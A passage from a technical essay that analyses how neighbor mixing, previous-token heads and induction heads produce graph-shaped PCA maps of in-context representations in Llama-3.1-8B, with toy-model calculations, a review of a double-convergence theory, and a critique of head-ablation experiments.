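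The toy model can combine the two kinds of circle. Suppose a text connects each day to the days two before and two after it, forming a new ring. The ring's smoothest patterns have λ = 0.62, so mixing multiplies their variance by 2.64. The calendar circle is a rougher pattern on this ring, with λ = −0.22, so mixing multiplies its variance by 0.60. The calendar circle remains in the first two components only if it started with more than about 4.4 times the variance of the new pattern. Park and colleagues found the calendar circle in those components, which fits the toy model if the circle started with enough variance or the mixing was weak.

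### Leaving out the word itself

The post examines only the plain sum of a word and its neighbor average. A new calculation from the same formulas shows how much the result depends on that choice.

If the neighbor average replaces the word's own vector, the variance of a pattern becomes λ² instead of (1 + λ)². The sign of λ no longer matters, so a sharply alternating pattern ends up with as much variance as a perfectly smooth one. On the four-word ring, apple and milk both become (b + s)/2, and bird and sand both become (a + m)/2. The square collapses to two points, each shared by two words that are not neighbors.

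The last column of the table shows the same problem on the ten-word ring. The alternating pattern comes first, and the single-wave patterns tie with the four-wave ones. The 4×4 grid also splits first into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Two neighbors on such a graph never share a neighbor, so without their own vectors nothing makes them similar. A seven-word ring has no perfect alternation, but its leading patterns would place words two steps apart next to each other on a ring.

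Including a small amount of the original vector prevents this. On the ten-word ring, the single-wave patterns lead as long as the word's own vector has at least about a tenth of the weight of the neighbor average. The residual stream adds the word's own vector automatically.

### What the value-output map changes

A real head does not add the neighbor's vector unchanged but passes it through its value-output map $M = W_O W_V$. The mixed vector is then $e_i$ plus M times the neighbor average. To find the variance of a pattern v, multiply each word's mixed vector by the word's number in v and add up the results. This gives $(I + \lambda M)g$, where $g = \sum_i v_i e_i$ is itself a random vector with no preferred direction. Its average squared length, divided by d, is

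$$1 + 2\tau\lambda + \kappa\lambda^2, \qquad \tau = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert M\rVert^2}{d}.$$

The trace tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and ‖M‖², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of all its squared entries. τ measures how much of the head's output lies along the input vector, and κ is the average factor by which the head multiplies a vector's squared length. For the identity map both equal 1, and the formula reduces to (1 + λ)².

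Only the term with τ distinguishes smooth patterns from alternating ones. On the ten-word ring, the single-wave patterns lead if τ is greater than about 0.1κ. So if a head writes vectors about as long as those it reads, an average cosine of 0.1 between the two is enough for the single-wave patterns to lead.

| Value-output map | τ | κ | Leading pattern | Share of the two single-wave patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
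| No mixing | 0 | 0 | none | 22% |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | single wave | 60% |
| Keeps 128 of 4,096 dimensions | 0.03 | 0.03 | single wave | 24% |
| Keeps 128 dimensions and makes them five times as long | 0.16 | 0.78 | single wave | 30% |
| Writes only in directions at right angles to those it reads | 0 | 1 | alternating | 25% |

The third row shows that a low-rank map does not by itself destroy the ring. However, mixing with this map increases the variance of the single-wave patterns by only 7%. Chance overlaps between ten random vectors in 4,096 dimensions spread the variances by a similar amount, so the ring would be hard to see. Several previous-token heads that copy different dimensions could together make the ring much clearer.

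If the starting vectors are random, one round of linear mixing on a ten-word ring can put at most about 66% of the variance into the single-wave patterns, because τ² cannot exceed κ in the formula. A larger share in a trained model would require more rounds of mixing, nonlinear processing or starting vectors that already favored the ring.

An induction circuit has to distinguish the two orders of a word pair, which favors keeping τ small by writing the trace of the previous word in separate directions. A head that did this completely would have τ = 0, as in the last row, and would not produce the ring as its leading pattern. But the threshold is low enough for one head to copy part of a vector in place and write the rest elsewhere. The alternating pattern would then also be strong, and with τ = 0.15 and κ = 1 it would come third, immediately after the ring. On the grid, it would appear as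 a chessboard pattern in one of the later components, which few plots show.

### Measurements of real previous-token heads

Elhage and colleagues tested whether heads copy by examining the eigenvalues of their value-output maps, whose sum equals the trace. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that they copy on average. This supports a positive τ only indirectly. The maps they tested include the model's input and output tables, so a positive eigenvalue means that attending to certain words raises the probability of those same words. A head can do this without writing along the words' original input vectors. Their count also covers all heads, not just previous-token heads.

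A closer comparison comes from *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which studies a small model trained to continue sequences in which each term is a multiple of the last one plus a constant. The model's first layer attends strongly to the previous token, and its value-output maps are closer to copying when given the model's own vectors than when given random ones. The paper hypothesizes that the heads copy within the directions that the embeddings occupy and write additional information outside them.

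Such a head would fit the toy model better than one would expect from its overall trace. If word vectors vary only in some directions, τ and κ become averages over those directions, weighted by how much the words vary along each. A map of rank 128 could then have a τ close to 1 if the words on the graph differed only along its 128 dimensions.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined previous-token heads in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters by splitting its weight matrices into simple pieces. The strongest previous-token head put only about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Most other heads in the same layer also attended to recent tokens, and removing a single piece of the layer's query matrix sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it.

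In the toy model, when each token puts 60% of its attention on its predecessor, the share of the single-wave patterns falls from 60% to about 48%. This assumes an identity map and that the remaining attention is spread evenly over the text. The evenly spread attention adds nearly the same vector to every word, and PCA removes that vector. But the head that Bushnaq and colleagues studied also attends to punctuation and line breaks, which a plain random walk doesn't have.

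Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what different heads copy. Compared with random maps, the heads overlapped about as much or slightly less in the directions they read from, and about as much or slightly more in the directions they wrote to. The researchers call these effects very weak. If the heads do read different directions, several together could pass on more of a word's vector than any one could. However, τ depends on whether each head writes along the directions it reads, and comparing heads with each other does not measure that.

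### The plane that contains the map

The toy model also predicts which plane of the residual stream the map should lie in. Each axis of the map is a weighted sum of the words' own vectors, and the weights are the words' numbers in one of the leading patterns. Moving the same words to new positions on the grid changes the weights, so the plane should change too.

jackransome tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, using the average of each word's last four occurrences. When the words and their positions stayed the same, the planes from different random walks were very similar. When the words stayed the same but moved to random positions, the planes were barely aligned. This surprised jackransome, who had expected the plane to depend mainly on the choice of words and who credits neighbor mixing with the explanation.

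The measure was the chordal distance, which is 0 for identical planes and about 1.41 for random planes in 4,096 dimensions. In the toy model, the axes for 16 fixed words must lie in a space of 15 dimensions, so two random arrangements should overlap slightly more than random planes do. Their expected distance is about 1.32, which fits the weak alignment jackransome found.

The result is evidence against the model using one fixed plane as a map for any set of words. It does not distinguish one round of mixing from other processes that smooth the words' own vectors over the graph, because any of them would make the map's plane depend on the words' positions.

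### Single occurrences

With an identity map, the model predicts that "bird" after "apple" and "apple" after "bird" both land on the same point, a + b, which can't be seen from the class means alone.

On the ten-word ring, each word would therefore have only two possible positions, one for each predecessor, and would share each of them with a neighbor. The point that two neighbors share lies in the same direction from the center as the midpoint of their class means, but about 11% farther out. No single occurrence of a word lies at its class mean.

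The post's plot of single activations is partly consistent with this, since occurrences of a word tend to lie between its own class mean and that of its predecessor. But a trained model has to distinguish "apple bird" from "bird apple". If the head copied vectors at 60% strength, "bird" after "apple" would become b + 0.6a and lie closer to bird, while "apple" after "bird" would lie closer to apple. Comparing the two orders along the same edge would therefore show roughly how much of the predecessor's vector is copied in its original direction.

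### Why the toy map appears too early

The toy model's attention pattern, value-output map and graph are the same after 100 words of text as after 1,000. Only the averaging could improve with longer text, because a class mean needs several occurrences before its predecessors balance out.

That balance comes quickly. A random walk on the 4×4 grid visits each corner about once every 24 words and each inner word about once every 12, so even the corners have appeared about eight times after 200 words. An uneven mix of predecessors also has little effect. On the ten-word ring, averaging only three occurrences of each word lowers the expected share of the single-wave patterns from 60% to about 55%.

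Park and colleagues used a fixed window of 50 positions, so their class means contain about as many occurrences at 200 words as at 1,400. The toy model therefore predicts equally clear maps at both lengths, but the grid in their pictures is considerably sharper at 1,400 words. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, which also uses a 50-token window for its grids, finds that the representations generally fit the graph better as the text grows. Averaging over more occurrences cannot explain this, so the individual representations must be changing.

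The post lists this among its limitations, noting that previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the text. The fixed properties of a single head cannot explain the delay, but the post suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory of mixing across both layers and context may explain it.

### Waves in the PCA of smooth data

Researchers in other fields have long known that PCA turns smooth data into regular shapes. The closest precedent for the toy model is *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018), which studies a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Each position is the sum of all steps so far, so the positions are a fixed matrix times a set of nearly orthogonal random vectors, just as the mixed words are (I + P) times E. The random vectors drop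 out in the same way, and the fixed matrix determines the components.

In the limit of a long walk, the k-th component is a wave and holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the smooth figure traced by combining two oscillations. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely, even though the walk was random.

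Smoothness along a hidden order has a similar effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyzes the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls, using a method closely related to PCA. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. The paper proves that a horseshoe arises whenever items lie along a line and the data capture only the distances between nearby items. The first two components are then approximately a sine and a cosine.

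In the graph tracing task, a line of words should therefore look like a horseshoe. In the toy model, the first two components are roughly (1, 1) at one end of a 16-word line, (0, −1) in the middle and (−1, 1) at the other end. The two ends are closer to each other in the plot than either is to the middle, although they are 15 steps apart in the graph. A ring with one missing edge is also a line, so a text that never used one of the ring's edges should produce a horseshoe instead of a closed circle.

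Similar results exist for other kinds of data. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components of physical systems on a regular lattice to the lattice's waves. In population genetics, nearby populations tend to be genetically similar. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes how this similarity creates periodic shapes in maps of the components, which can obscure the traces of actual migrations. The paper proposes a version of PCA that corrects for the similarity.

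Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's neuroscience paper on such "phantom oscillations", which PCA finds in data that are merely smooth or shifted in time. They warn that very different data can have similar components, so the components are weak evidence of what produced the data.

This warning applies only partly to the grid plots, because the order of the words in them is real information. Many data sets produce horseshoes like the House ones, but the order of the House members along theirs broadly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal they were. Similarly, a grid plot shows that neighboring words have more similar representations than distant ones, though the shape alone cannot show what made them similar.

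The order of the components is more informative. In phantom oscillations, the slowest waves come first, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains in defending its own PCA plots against this objection. Its model learned properties of atomic nuclei, and the first two components of its proton-number vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothing would have left this alternating pattern to the last components.

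## Repeated mixing over many layers and a long context

One round of neighbor mixing gives the same map at any point in a text, but the grid in Llama-3.1-8B becomes clearer between 200 and 1,400 words. A transformer also mixes its tokens in every layer. Yang and colleagues presented a theory at NeurIPS 2025 that covers both depth and context length, which they call double convergence. As the text gets longer, the vectors for all occurrences of a word approach a common vector, and with more layers, these common vectors approach the smoothest patterns of the graph.

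### A deep transformer with given attention

The theory describes a transformer with one attention head per layer. The weights do not come from queries and keys but are given in advance. In each layer, position k takes a weighted average of the vectors up to that point, and a function σ transforms the result:

$$u_k = \sum_{j \le k} a_{kj}\, v_j, \qquad v_k^{\text{new}} = \sigma(u_k).$$

The function σ represents everything a layer does to each position separately, including the feed-forward network and normalization. The main version has no residual connection, so the result replaces the old vector. The text starts with each word once and then continues as a random walk over the graph.

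The theory works only if attention does not concentrate too heavily on the beginning of the text. Yang and colleagues call an attention map "nice" if, for some constant ψ, every position k puts at most ψj/k of its weight on the first j positions. With ψ = 2, for example, position 1,000 can put at most 20% of its weight on the first 100 positions.

Attention must also follow a rule f that assigns a set of words to each word. A position that holds word x may attend only to words in f(x), and it must divide its weight among them roughly in proportion to how often each has appeared so far. Suppose f assigns "bird" its graph neighbors, "apple" and "milk", which have appeared 30 and 60 times. A position that holds "bird" then puts about a third of its weight on the occurrences of "apple" and two thirds on those of "milk". The shares may be off by at most ψ/√k.

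Each layer's attention is a blend of four kinds of connection:

| Connection | Where word x attends | Effect on the vector of x |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | earlier occurrences of x, and x itself | keeps it in place |
| Graph neighbor | occurrences of x's neighbors | moves it toward the neighbors |
| Any word | all words | adds the same vector to every word |
| First token | the first position of the text | adds the same vector to every word |

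The last row reflects how trained models often put much of their attention on the first token, regardless of its content. PCA removes any vector that all words share, so only the first two kinds of connection affect the map.

### Convergence within a layer

Suppose every representation of word x at position k lies within γ/√k of a common vector $z_x$. Yang and colleagues prove that after a nice attention map that follows the rule f, the representations again lie within a constant times 1/√k of a common vector, which is now

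$$z'_x = \frac{1}{\Pi_x} \sum_{y \in f(x)} \pi_y\, z_y .$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of a long walk that consists of word y, and $\Pi_x$ is the combined share of all the words in f(x). The result holds for at least 99.9% of random walks. The new constant grows with ψ, γ, the length of the longest common vector, and the logarithm of the text's length. In the first layer γ is zero, because a word's embedding is the same wherever it appears.

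Some error remains because the vectors that a position averages have not fully converged, the attention weights only approximate the words' frequencies so far, and these frequencies still differ from their long-run values. Limiting the weight on early positions keeps the least converged vectors from dominating the average. For example, if position 100 attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions, the average of 1/√j over those positions is 0.186, less than twice the value of 0.1 at position 100.

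This could explain why the grid appears late, since 1/√k falls by a factor of about 2.6 between positions 200 and 1,400. But only part of this rate is derived. The shrinking error in the attention shares is an assumption, and a model has no information early in the context about which words are neighbors. The delay may come mainly from how the model's attention comes to pick out those neighbors, which the theory does not explain.

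### Convergence across layers

Let s be the weight on same-word connections and b the weight on neighbor connections. Leaving aside σ and the vector that all words share, one layer changes the common vectors to

$$z'_x = s\,z_x + b \sum_y \frac{w_{xy}}{d_x}\, z_y, \qquad w_{xy} = \pi_x \pi_y \ \text{ for neighbors}, \qquad d_x = \sum_y w_{xy}.$$

The numbers $w_{xy}$ define a reweighted graph with the same edges as the original, but edges between frequent words have more weight. Its patterns again have eigenvalues λ, which are close to 1 for smooth patterns and close to −1 for patterns that alternate along the edges. Each layer multiplies a pattern by s + bλ, so L identical layers multiply it by (s + bλ)^L. Even if each layer amplifies smooth patterns only slightly more than others, the ratio between them grows exponentially with depth. Yang and colleagues call this a low-frequency bias because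 smooth patterns vary slowly over the graph.

Their second theorem adds the function σ. It ranks the non-constant patterns by the size of s + bλ and divides them into a leading group and the rest. Let $\lambda_q$ belong to the last leading pattern and $\lambda_{q+1}$ to the one after it. The proof needs the following condition in every layer, for some fixed ε > 0:

$$\frac{|s + b\lambda_{q+1}|}{|s + b\lambda_q|} \cdot \frac{\gamma_{\text{rest}}}{\gamma_{\text{lead}}} \le 1 - \epsilon.$$

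The function σ enlarges the remaining patterns by at most a factor of $\gamma_{\text{rest}}$ and the leading ones by at least a factor of $\gamma_{\text{lead}}$. If the condition holds, with probability at least 0.99 the strength of the remaining patterns relative to the leading ones goes to zero as first the context length and then the number of layers goes to infinity.

The order of these limits matters. In the proof, the bound on the error carried into each layer at least doubles from one layer to the next, because ψ is at least 1. Offsetting eight doublings would take about 65,000 times as much text. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a 32-layer model after 1,400 words.

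### Eight layers on the ten-word ring

On a ring, all words are equally frequent, so the reweighted graph has the same patterns as the original. If each layer puts half its weight on the word itself and half on the word's neighbors, it multiplies a pattern by (1 + λ)/2. This factor is 0.905 for patterns with one wave around the ring and 0.655 for those with two. The table shows both kinds across layers when all patterns start at the same strength.

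| Layers | Single-wave strength | Two-wave strength | Two-wave relative to single-wave | Variance in the two single-wave patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 72% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 52% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 27% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 7.5% | 99% |

One layer gives the same 60% as the one-step model. After eight layers, almost all that remains is a circle with the words in ring order.

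Larger graphs need many more layers. On a ring of 100 words, the two-wave patterns would still have 91% of the strength of the single-wave patterns after 32 layers. If this kind of mixing produces the maps, a 32-layer model should therefore form much blurrier maps of large rings than of small ones.

### Residual connections and feed-forward networks

Real transformers add attention's output to the old vector. An appendix to the paper treats this as extra same-word weight, which changes the factor for each pattern to 1 + s + bλ. The smooth patterns still come to dominate, but more slowly. In the ring example, the two-wave patterns have 32% of the single-wave strength after eight layers instead of 7.5%, and they take 19 layers to fall below 7.5%.

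This treatment leaves out the value-output map. As in the one-step model, smooth patterns gain an advantage only to the extent that the map copies vectors in their original direction.

The condition on σ is harder to satisfy. In the ring example, σ meets it only if it favors the rougher patterns by less than 38% per layer without a residual connection, or by less than 15% with one. Yang and colleagues show that σ can have the required bounds if it is an invertible linear map or a chain of such maps. But feed-forward networks are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function can create rough patterns from smooth ones. For example, many networks set negative numbers to zero. Doing this to a single wave around the ring leaves one hump and a flat stretch, and this shape contains a two-wave pattern that the original wave did not. The required bound would then be infinite. The theorem allows nonlinear layers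 in principle, but the paper does not show that any ordinary feed-forward network meets the condition.

### Comparison with graph convolution

The calculation closely resembles a graph convolutional network, a type of neural network for graph data that Kipf and Welling introduced in 2016. Each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbors and then applies a learned transformation. Researchers in that field already knew that repeated averaging favors smooth patterns. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* describes the theory as "graph-convolution-like" and suggests that it may explain more completely how the map emerges.

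A graph convolutional network receives the list of edges as input, whereas a language model has to work out the edges from the text. The theory builds the edges into its attention as connections between neighbors, so the attention contains the graph before the representations do. It explains how a model that attends to neighbors would develop a map, but not how the model identifies its neighbors.

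### Attention in Llama-3.1-8B

Yang and colleagues checked their assumption by adding up the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, more than 72% of a head's attention went to the same word, a graph neighbor, or the first token. They left the any-word connection out of the total because it would cover all of the attention.

This total should be compared with a baseline. On the 4×4 grid, a head that attended evenly to the whole text would put about 28% of its weight on the same word and its neighbors, because these words make up that share of the walk. A head that attended only to the first token would score 100% without contributing to the map, and the paper does not break the total down by kind. The count also does not test whether heads divide their weight among the neighbors by frequency, as the proof requires.

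### Energy that falls without vanishing

Park and colleagues proposed that the model minimizes Dirichlet energy. Yang and colleagues object that this does not explain why a model would do so, or why the energy levels off above zero when zero is easy to reach. In Yang and colleagues' theory, rough patterns lose strength and leave the smooth ones, which have low but positive energy.

They tested this by measuring the energy of separate patterns in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, after rescaling the representations to the same overall size in every layer. The total energy fell from layer to layer, while the energy in the two smoothest of the plotted patterns rose, as expected from a shift toward smooth patterns. The rescaling matters because the attention in the model shrinks smooth patterns too. In the ring example, even the single-wave patterns lose more than half their strength in eight layers,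 so without σ or a residual connection the energy would eventually vanish. The measurements compare layers, whereas Park and colleagues' hypothesis is about energy falling as the context grows.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan et al., 2026) measured how the energy changes with context length in the same model, using a ring of 16 words and the class means at layer 26. The energy, divided by the overall variance, was 0.785 for a short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 words. It did not fall, although the ring became clearly visible in the first two principal components.

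On this scale, unrelated random vectors average 1.07, one round of neighbor mixing at full strength gives 0.40, and a perfect circle, as the theory predicts, gives 0.08. The model's representations are therefore much closer to random vectors than to the theorem's limit. They can still produce a ring in PCA, because the single-wave patterns only have to be stronger than each of the others. If the other patterns shared the remaining variance equally, the two single-wave patterns would hold about 34% of the variance at an energy of 0.83, compared with 13% for random vectors.

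*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports a general fall in relative energy, which agrees better with the theory. But OLMo 2 later loses its map of a 16-word line, which does not fit the theory, because there more context only brings the representations closer to their limit.

### The suppression of original meanings

The theory could also explain why words lose their usual associations. The words' positions before any mixing can be written as a sum of patterns on the new graph. Because the words' places on the graph are unrelated to their meanings, much of the original arrangement consists of rough patterns, which repeated mixing removes. In Park and colleagues' ring, apple and orange separate in the deeper layers, which fits this account.

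The days of the week are a harder case. The scrambled ring connects each day to the days two before and two after it. If the calendar circle and the new ring start at equal strength, and each layer has a residual connection and splits attention equally between the same word and its neighbors, 21 layers would reduce the calendar circle to about 0.4% of the new ring's strength. Park and colleagues found that the calendar circle was still stronger at layer 21. The actual mixing must be much weaker than in this example, or other parts of the model must restore the calendar circle.

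### Adding 1% noise

Yang and colleagues also predicted that in-context learning should tolerate occasional errors in the text. They gave the random walk a 1% chance at each step of jumping to a randomly chosen word. They then counted the transitions over the last 500 words that did not follow an edge, both in the text and in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. The text's error rate stayed constant, which on a 4×4 grid would mean about four invalid transitions per 500 words. The model's errors gradually disappeared as the context grew.

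The theory correctly predicts this robustness, but simple copying would also produce it. After many visits to an inner word of the grid, each of its four neighbors has followed it about 25% of the time, and any particular wrong word about 0.06%. A mechanism that predicts the most frequent successor would therefore almost never choose a wrong word. The theory also covers only representations, not how the model turns them into predictions.

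### The squeezed edge of the grid

Yang and colleagues use the reweighted graph to explain why the published grid pictures narrow toward the edge. They plot the second and third eigenvectors of a matrix M, whose entries are $w_{xy}/\sqrt{d_x d_y}$, next to the first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B at positions 2,360 to 2,560. The two plots look very similar.

However, to get the coordinates that the theory predicts for the words, we must divide each eigenvector's entry for word x by $\sqrt{d_x}$, which is more than twice as large for inner words as for corner words. This division removes most of the squeezing. In the middle two rows of the grid, the outer gaps are 36% as wide as the middle gap if the eigenvectors of M are used directly as coordinates, but 73% as wide after the division. The ordinary spectral embedding gives 71%.

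A calculation from the update formula, with random starting vectors and equal same-word and neighbor weight, shows what the frequencies contribute.

| Width of the outer gaps relative to the middle gap | Neighbors weighted by frequency | Neighbors weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 43% | 49% |
| After very many layers | 73% | 62% |

Weighting by frequency squeezes the edge further after a single layer but has the opposite effect in the theorem's limit. Strong squeezing in a trained model would therefore suggest that the mixing is far from complete. Comparing single components with the ordinary spectral embedding cannot distinguish the candidates, because they are too similar. The cosine similarity with that embedding is 0.999 for the converted coordinates and 0.97 for the unconverted ones, while Park and colleagues measured about 0.95 for the model.

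### Neighbors anywhere in the text and the previous token

The neighbor connection in this theory selects words by identity, whereas a previous-token head selects them by position. In the sequence "apple bird", a previous-token head adds information from that particular apple to bird. A neighbor connection draws on earlier occurrences of apple, milk and any other neighbor of bird, wherever they are in the text. A previous-token head also fails the theory's condition because it puts all its weight on one neighbor at a time.

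Yang and colleagues present their attention maps as a generalization of induction heads, which do find neighbors throughout the text. But an ideal induction head attends only to the words that followed earlier occurrences of bird. In a long random walk, each neighbor follows bird equally often, so the head would weight the neighbors equally rather than by their overall frequency. Its mixing would correspond to the right-hand column of the table above.

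The two mechanisms should affect single occurrences of a word differently. Late in a long text, all occurrences of "bird" should approach one common vector if neighbor connections dominate, but remain separate according to the word before them if previous-token mixing dominates. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* plots the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk and finds that the same word forms distinct clusters depending on the word before it. The representations at that depth have therefore not converged to one vector per word, although the theory assumes that they do in long texts.

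The smoothing across layers does not depend on this assumption. Suppose every layer gives each position a weight of s on itself and b on the previous position. After L layers, a position contains words from up to L steps back. Averaging over all occurrences of a word turns each step back into one round of neighbor averaging, so L layers again multiply each pattern in the class means by (s + bλ)^L. On the ten-word ring, this gives the same table as before, even though the individual occurrences never converge. Repeated previous-token mixing could explain why the map is smoother in deeper layers, but not why it becomes clearer as the text grows, because its weights are the same throughout the text.

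## Removing heads and directions from a trained model

Mixing with the previous position and mixing by word identity can both turn a random walk into a map of its graph. Researchers can test which one produces the map in Llama-3.1-8B by ablation, which means removing part of the model and seeing what changes. Two blog posts from March 2026 report such experiments on the 4×4 grid. Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* describes removing attention heads, and jackransome's post describes removing the directions that contain the map.

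### Accuracy without induction or previous-token heads

Arditi used two rankings of Llama's heads, one by induction score and one by previous-token score. He set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in a ranking to zero while the model processed 16 random walks of 1,400 words, one from each starting word. As a control, he removed 32 random heads from outside the top 32 of both rankings, and repeated this with four different sets.

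| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20, so removing 32 previous-token heads (3% of the total) eliminates about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing 32 induction heads eliminates about 70%.

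The two rankings also differ in how accuracy changes over the text. Accuracy is lower without the top induction heads but keeps rising as the text goes on, whereas it levels off without the top previous-token heads. Induction circuits would behave this way, because the model cannot look up earlier word pairs without the traces that previous-token heads leave. When only the top induction heads are removed, weaker ones can still look up these pairs, and they benefit from more text.

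Other experiments confirm that a ranking by attention can miss part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five highest-ranked induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its improvement on repeated text, depending on the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zeroing all the induction heads identified in three models learning artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion stayed above it.

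In the abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi writes that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. The ablations show only that the model needs its induction heads, not that these heads are sufficient. The accuracy of 0.40 without the top 32 induction heads could come from weaker induction heads or from a different mechanism.

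The accuracy measure complicates the result for previous-token heads. A random walk can step back, so the word just before the current one is always a valid answer. A model that only repeated this word would score 1.0 without remembering any earlier pair. Previous-token heads could therefore raise accuracy directly, in which case removing them would lower it even in a model without induction heads. The plateau in accuracy is better evidence for induction than the size of the drop, because repeating the previous word works as well after 100 words as after 1,000 and so cannot explain why accuracy stops rising.

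Random text avoids this problem because the preceding token is not a correct answer there. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested three models with about one billion active parameters on texts that contain A followed by B, then unrelated tokens, then A again. The intact models predicted B in only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% of cases. After Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each, these figures fell to 0%, 0% and 0.30%. Induction in these models depends on a small number of previous-token heads, as the standard account of the circuit predicts.

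### Which heads the map depends on

Arditi also plotted the class means at layer 26 after each kind of removal. The words still form a recognizable grid after the top 32 induction heads are removed, but removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroys it.

The first result is evidence against mixing by word identity. Induction heads are the best-known heads in real models that could mix neighbors from anywhere in the text, so removing 32 of them should have blurred the map if their output created it.

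Together, the two results favor mixing with the previous position, because the map remains when the main induction heads are removed but disappears when the previous-token heads are removed. The second result alone can't distinguish the two kinds of mixing. Removing previous-token heads stops them from adding the preceding word's vector, but it also prevents induction heads from finding neighbors, so the map would disappear whichever kind of mixing produced it.

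The incomplete removal weakens this argument. The remaining heads still raise accuracy as the text grows, so some of them probably still attend to neighbors throughout the text. The ranking could also miss heads that mix by identity. In the repeated random text, a head that attends to all of a word's neighbors would split its attention between the tokens before and after the word's earlier copy, which would lower its induction score.

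The two kinds of mixing could also be combined. Some heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, and neither of Arditi's rankings measures this behavior. Suppose a previous-token head has already added a neighbor's vector to each occurrence of "bird". A later head that averages over these occurrences would give the current "bird" a mixture of all its neighbors' vectors. This process would still work after induction heads were removed but would fail without previous-token heads, which matches the experiment. It would also use more of the text as the text grows, which a previous-token head alone cannot do.

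A method from Olsson and colleagues could separate the direct effect of previous-token heads from their effect on induction heads. The researcher first runs the model normally and records the attention weights, then runs it again with some heads removed and makes the later heads use the recorded weights. The later heads then attend to the same tokens as in the first run, even though the removed heads no longer contribute to the residual stream. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) applies this method to a small model. Removing the model's three previous-token heads had little effect on accuracy as long as the second layer kept its usual attention weights, so the heads mattered mainly because they determined which tokens the second layer attended to.

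Neither Arditi nor jackransome tried this on the grid task. If the map still vanished when induction heads attended normally, that would mean the map depends on the direct addition of the preceding word. If the map survived, the vectors that later heads copy from neighbors would be enough to produce it.

### Side effects of setting heads to zero

Zeroing a head removes the information it carried, but it can also disrupt later layers, which learned to work with the head's usual output. That output may have a large average value, so zero can be as unusual for those layers as a wrong signal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this disruption spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the head's information.

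One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. Like zero, this constant contains no information about the particular text, so any extra damage from using zero must be due to spoofing. One comparison of these methods used GPT-2 small and sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zeroing caused and 33.0% of the damage caused by using the component's average output. These figures come from one small model and include many components that hardly matter for the task, so the percentages for Llama's previous-token heads could be very different.

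Replacing each head's output with its average would suit the grid experiment better than zeroing it. The average is the same for every word, so PCA removes it, and the replacement eliminates all information about neighbors, as zeroing does. But later layers would receive input more like what they received in training. If the map still vanished, spoofing would be a less likely explanation.

The random control partly addresses this concern, since zeroing 32 other heads lowers accuracy by only about five percentage points. But those heads were not chosen to match the layers of the previous-token heads. In the three models that Xu studied, previous-token heads were concentrated in the first four layers, where damage can affect all later layers. If the same is true of Llama, zeroing 32 heads drawn from anywhere in the model could do less damage simply because more of them are in later layers.

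As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers. This did not reduce accuracy in two of the models, but lowered it from 4.80% to 1.30% in the third. The control for previous-token heads is uncertain, because Xu lists exactly the same control scores for removing induction heads, although that experiment removed fewer heads from partly different layers.

Many tasks may also depend on the removed heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward networks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. On average, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method of finding the components, the difference was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between tasks came from feed-forward networks, which Arditi left in place. Still,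 testing an unrelated task after removing the previous-token heads would show how much of the damage is specific to graphs.

Arditi does not plot the map with random heads removed. The plot without induction heads partly makes up for this, because it shows that removing 32 heads does not necessarily destroy the grid. The plots also show only the first two principal components, so a grid that disappears from them could still exist in later components, as the new ring does in the weekday experiment. Reporting the Dirichlet energy before and after removal would help show whether the grid survives.

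### Single occurrences on the map

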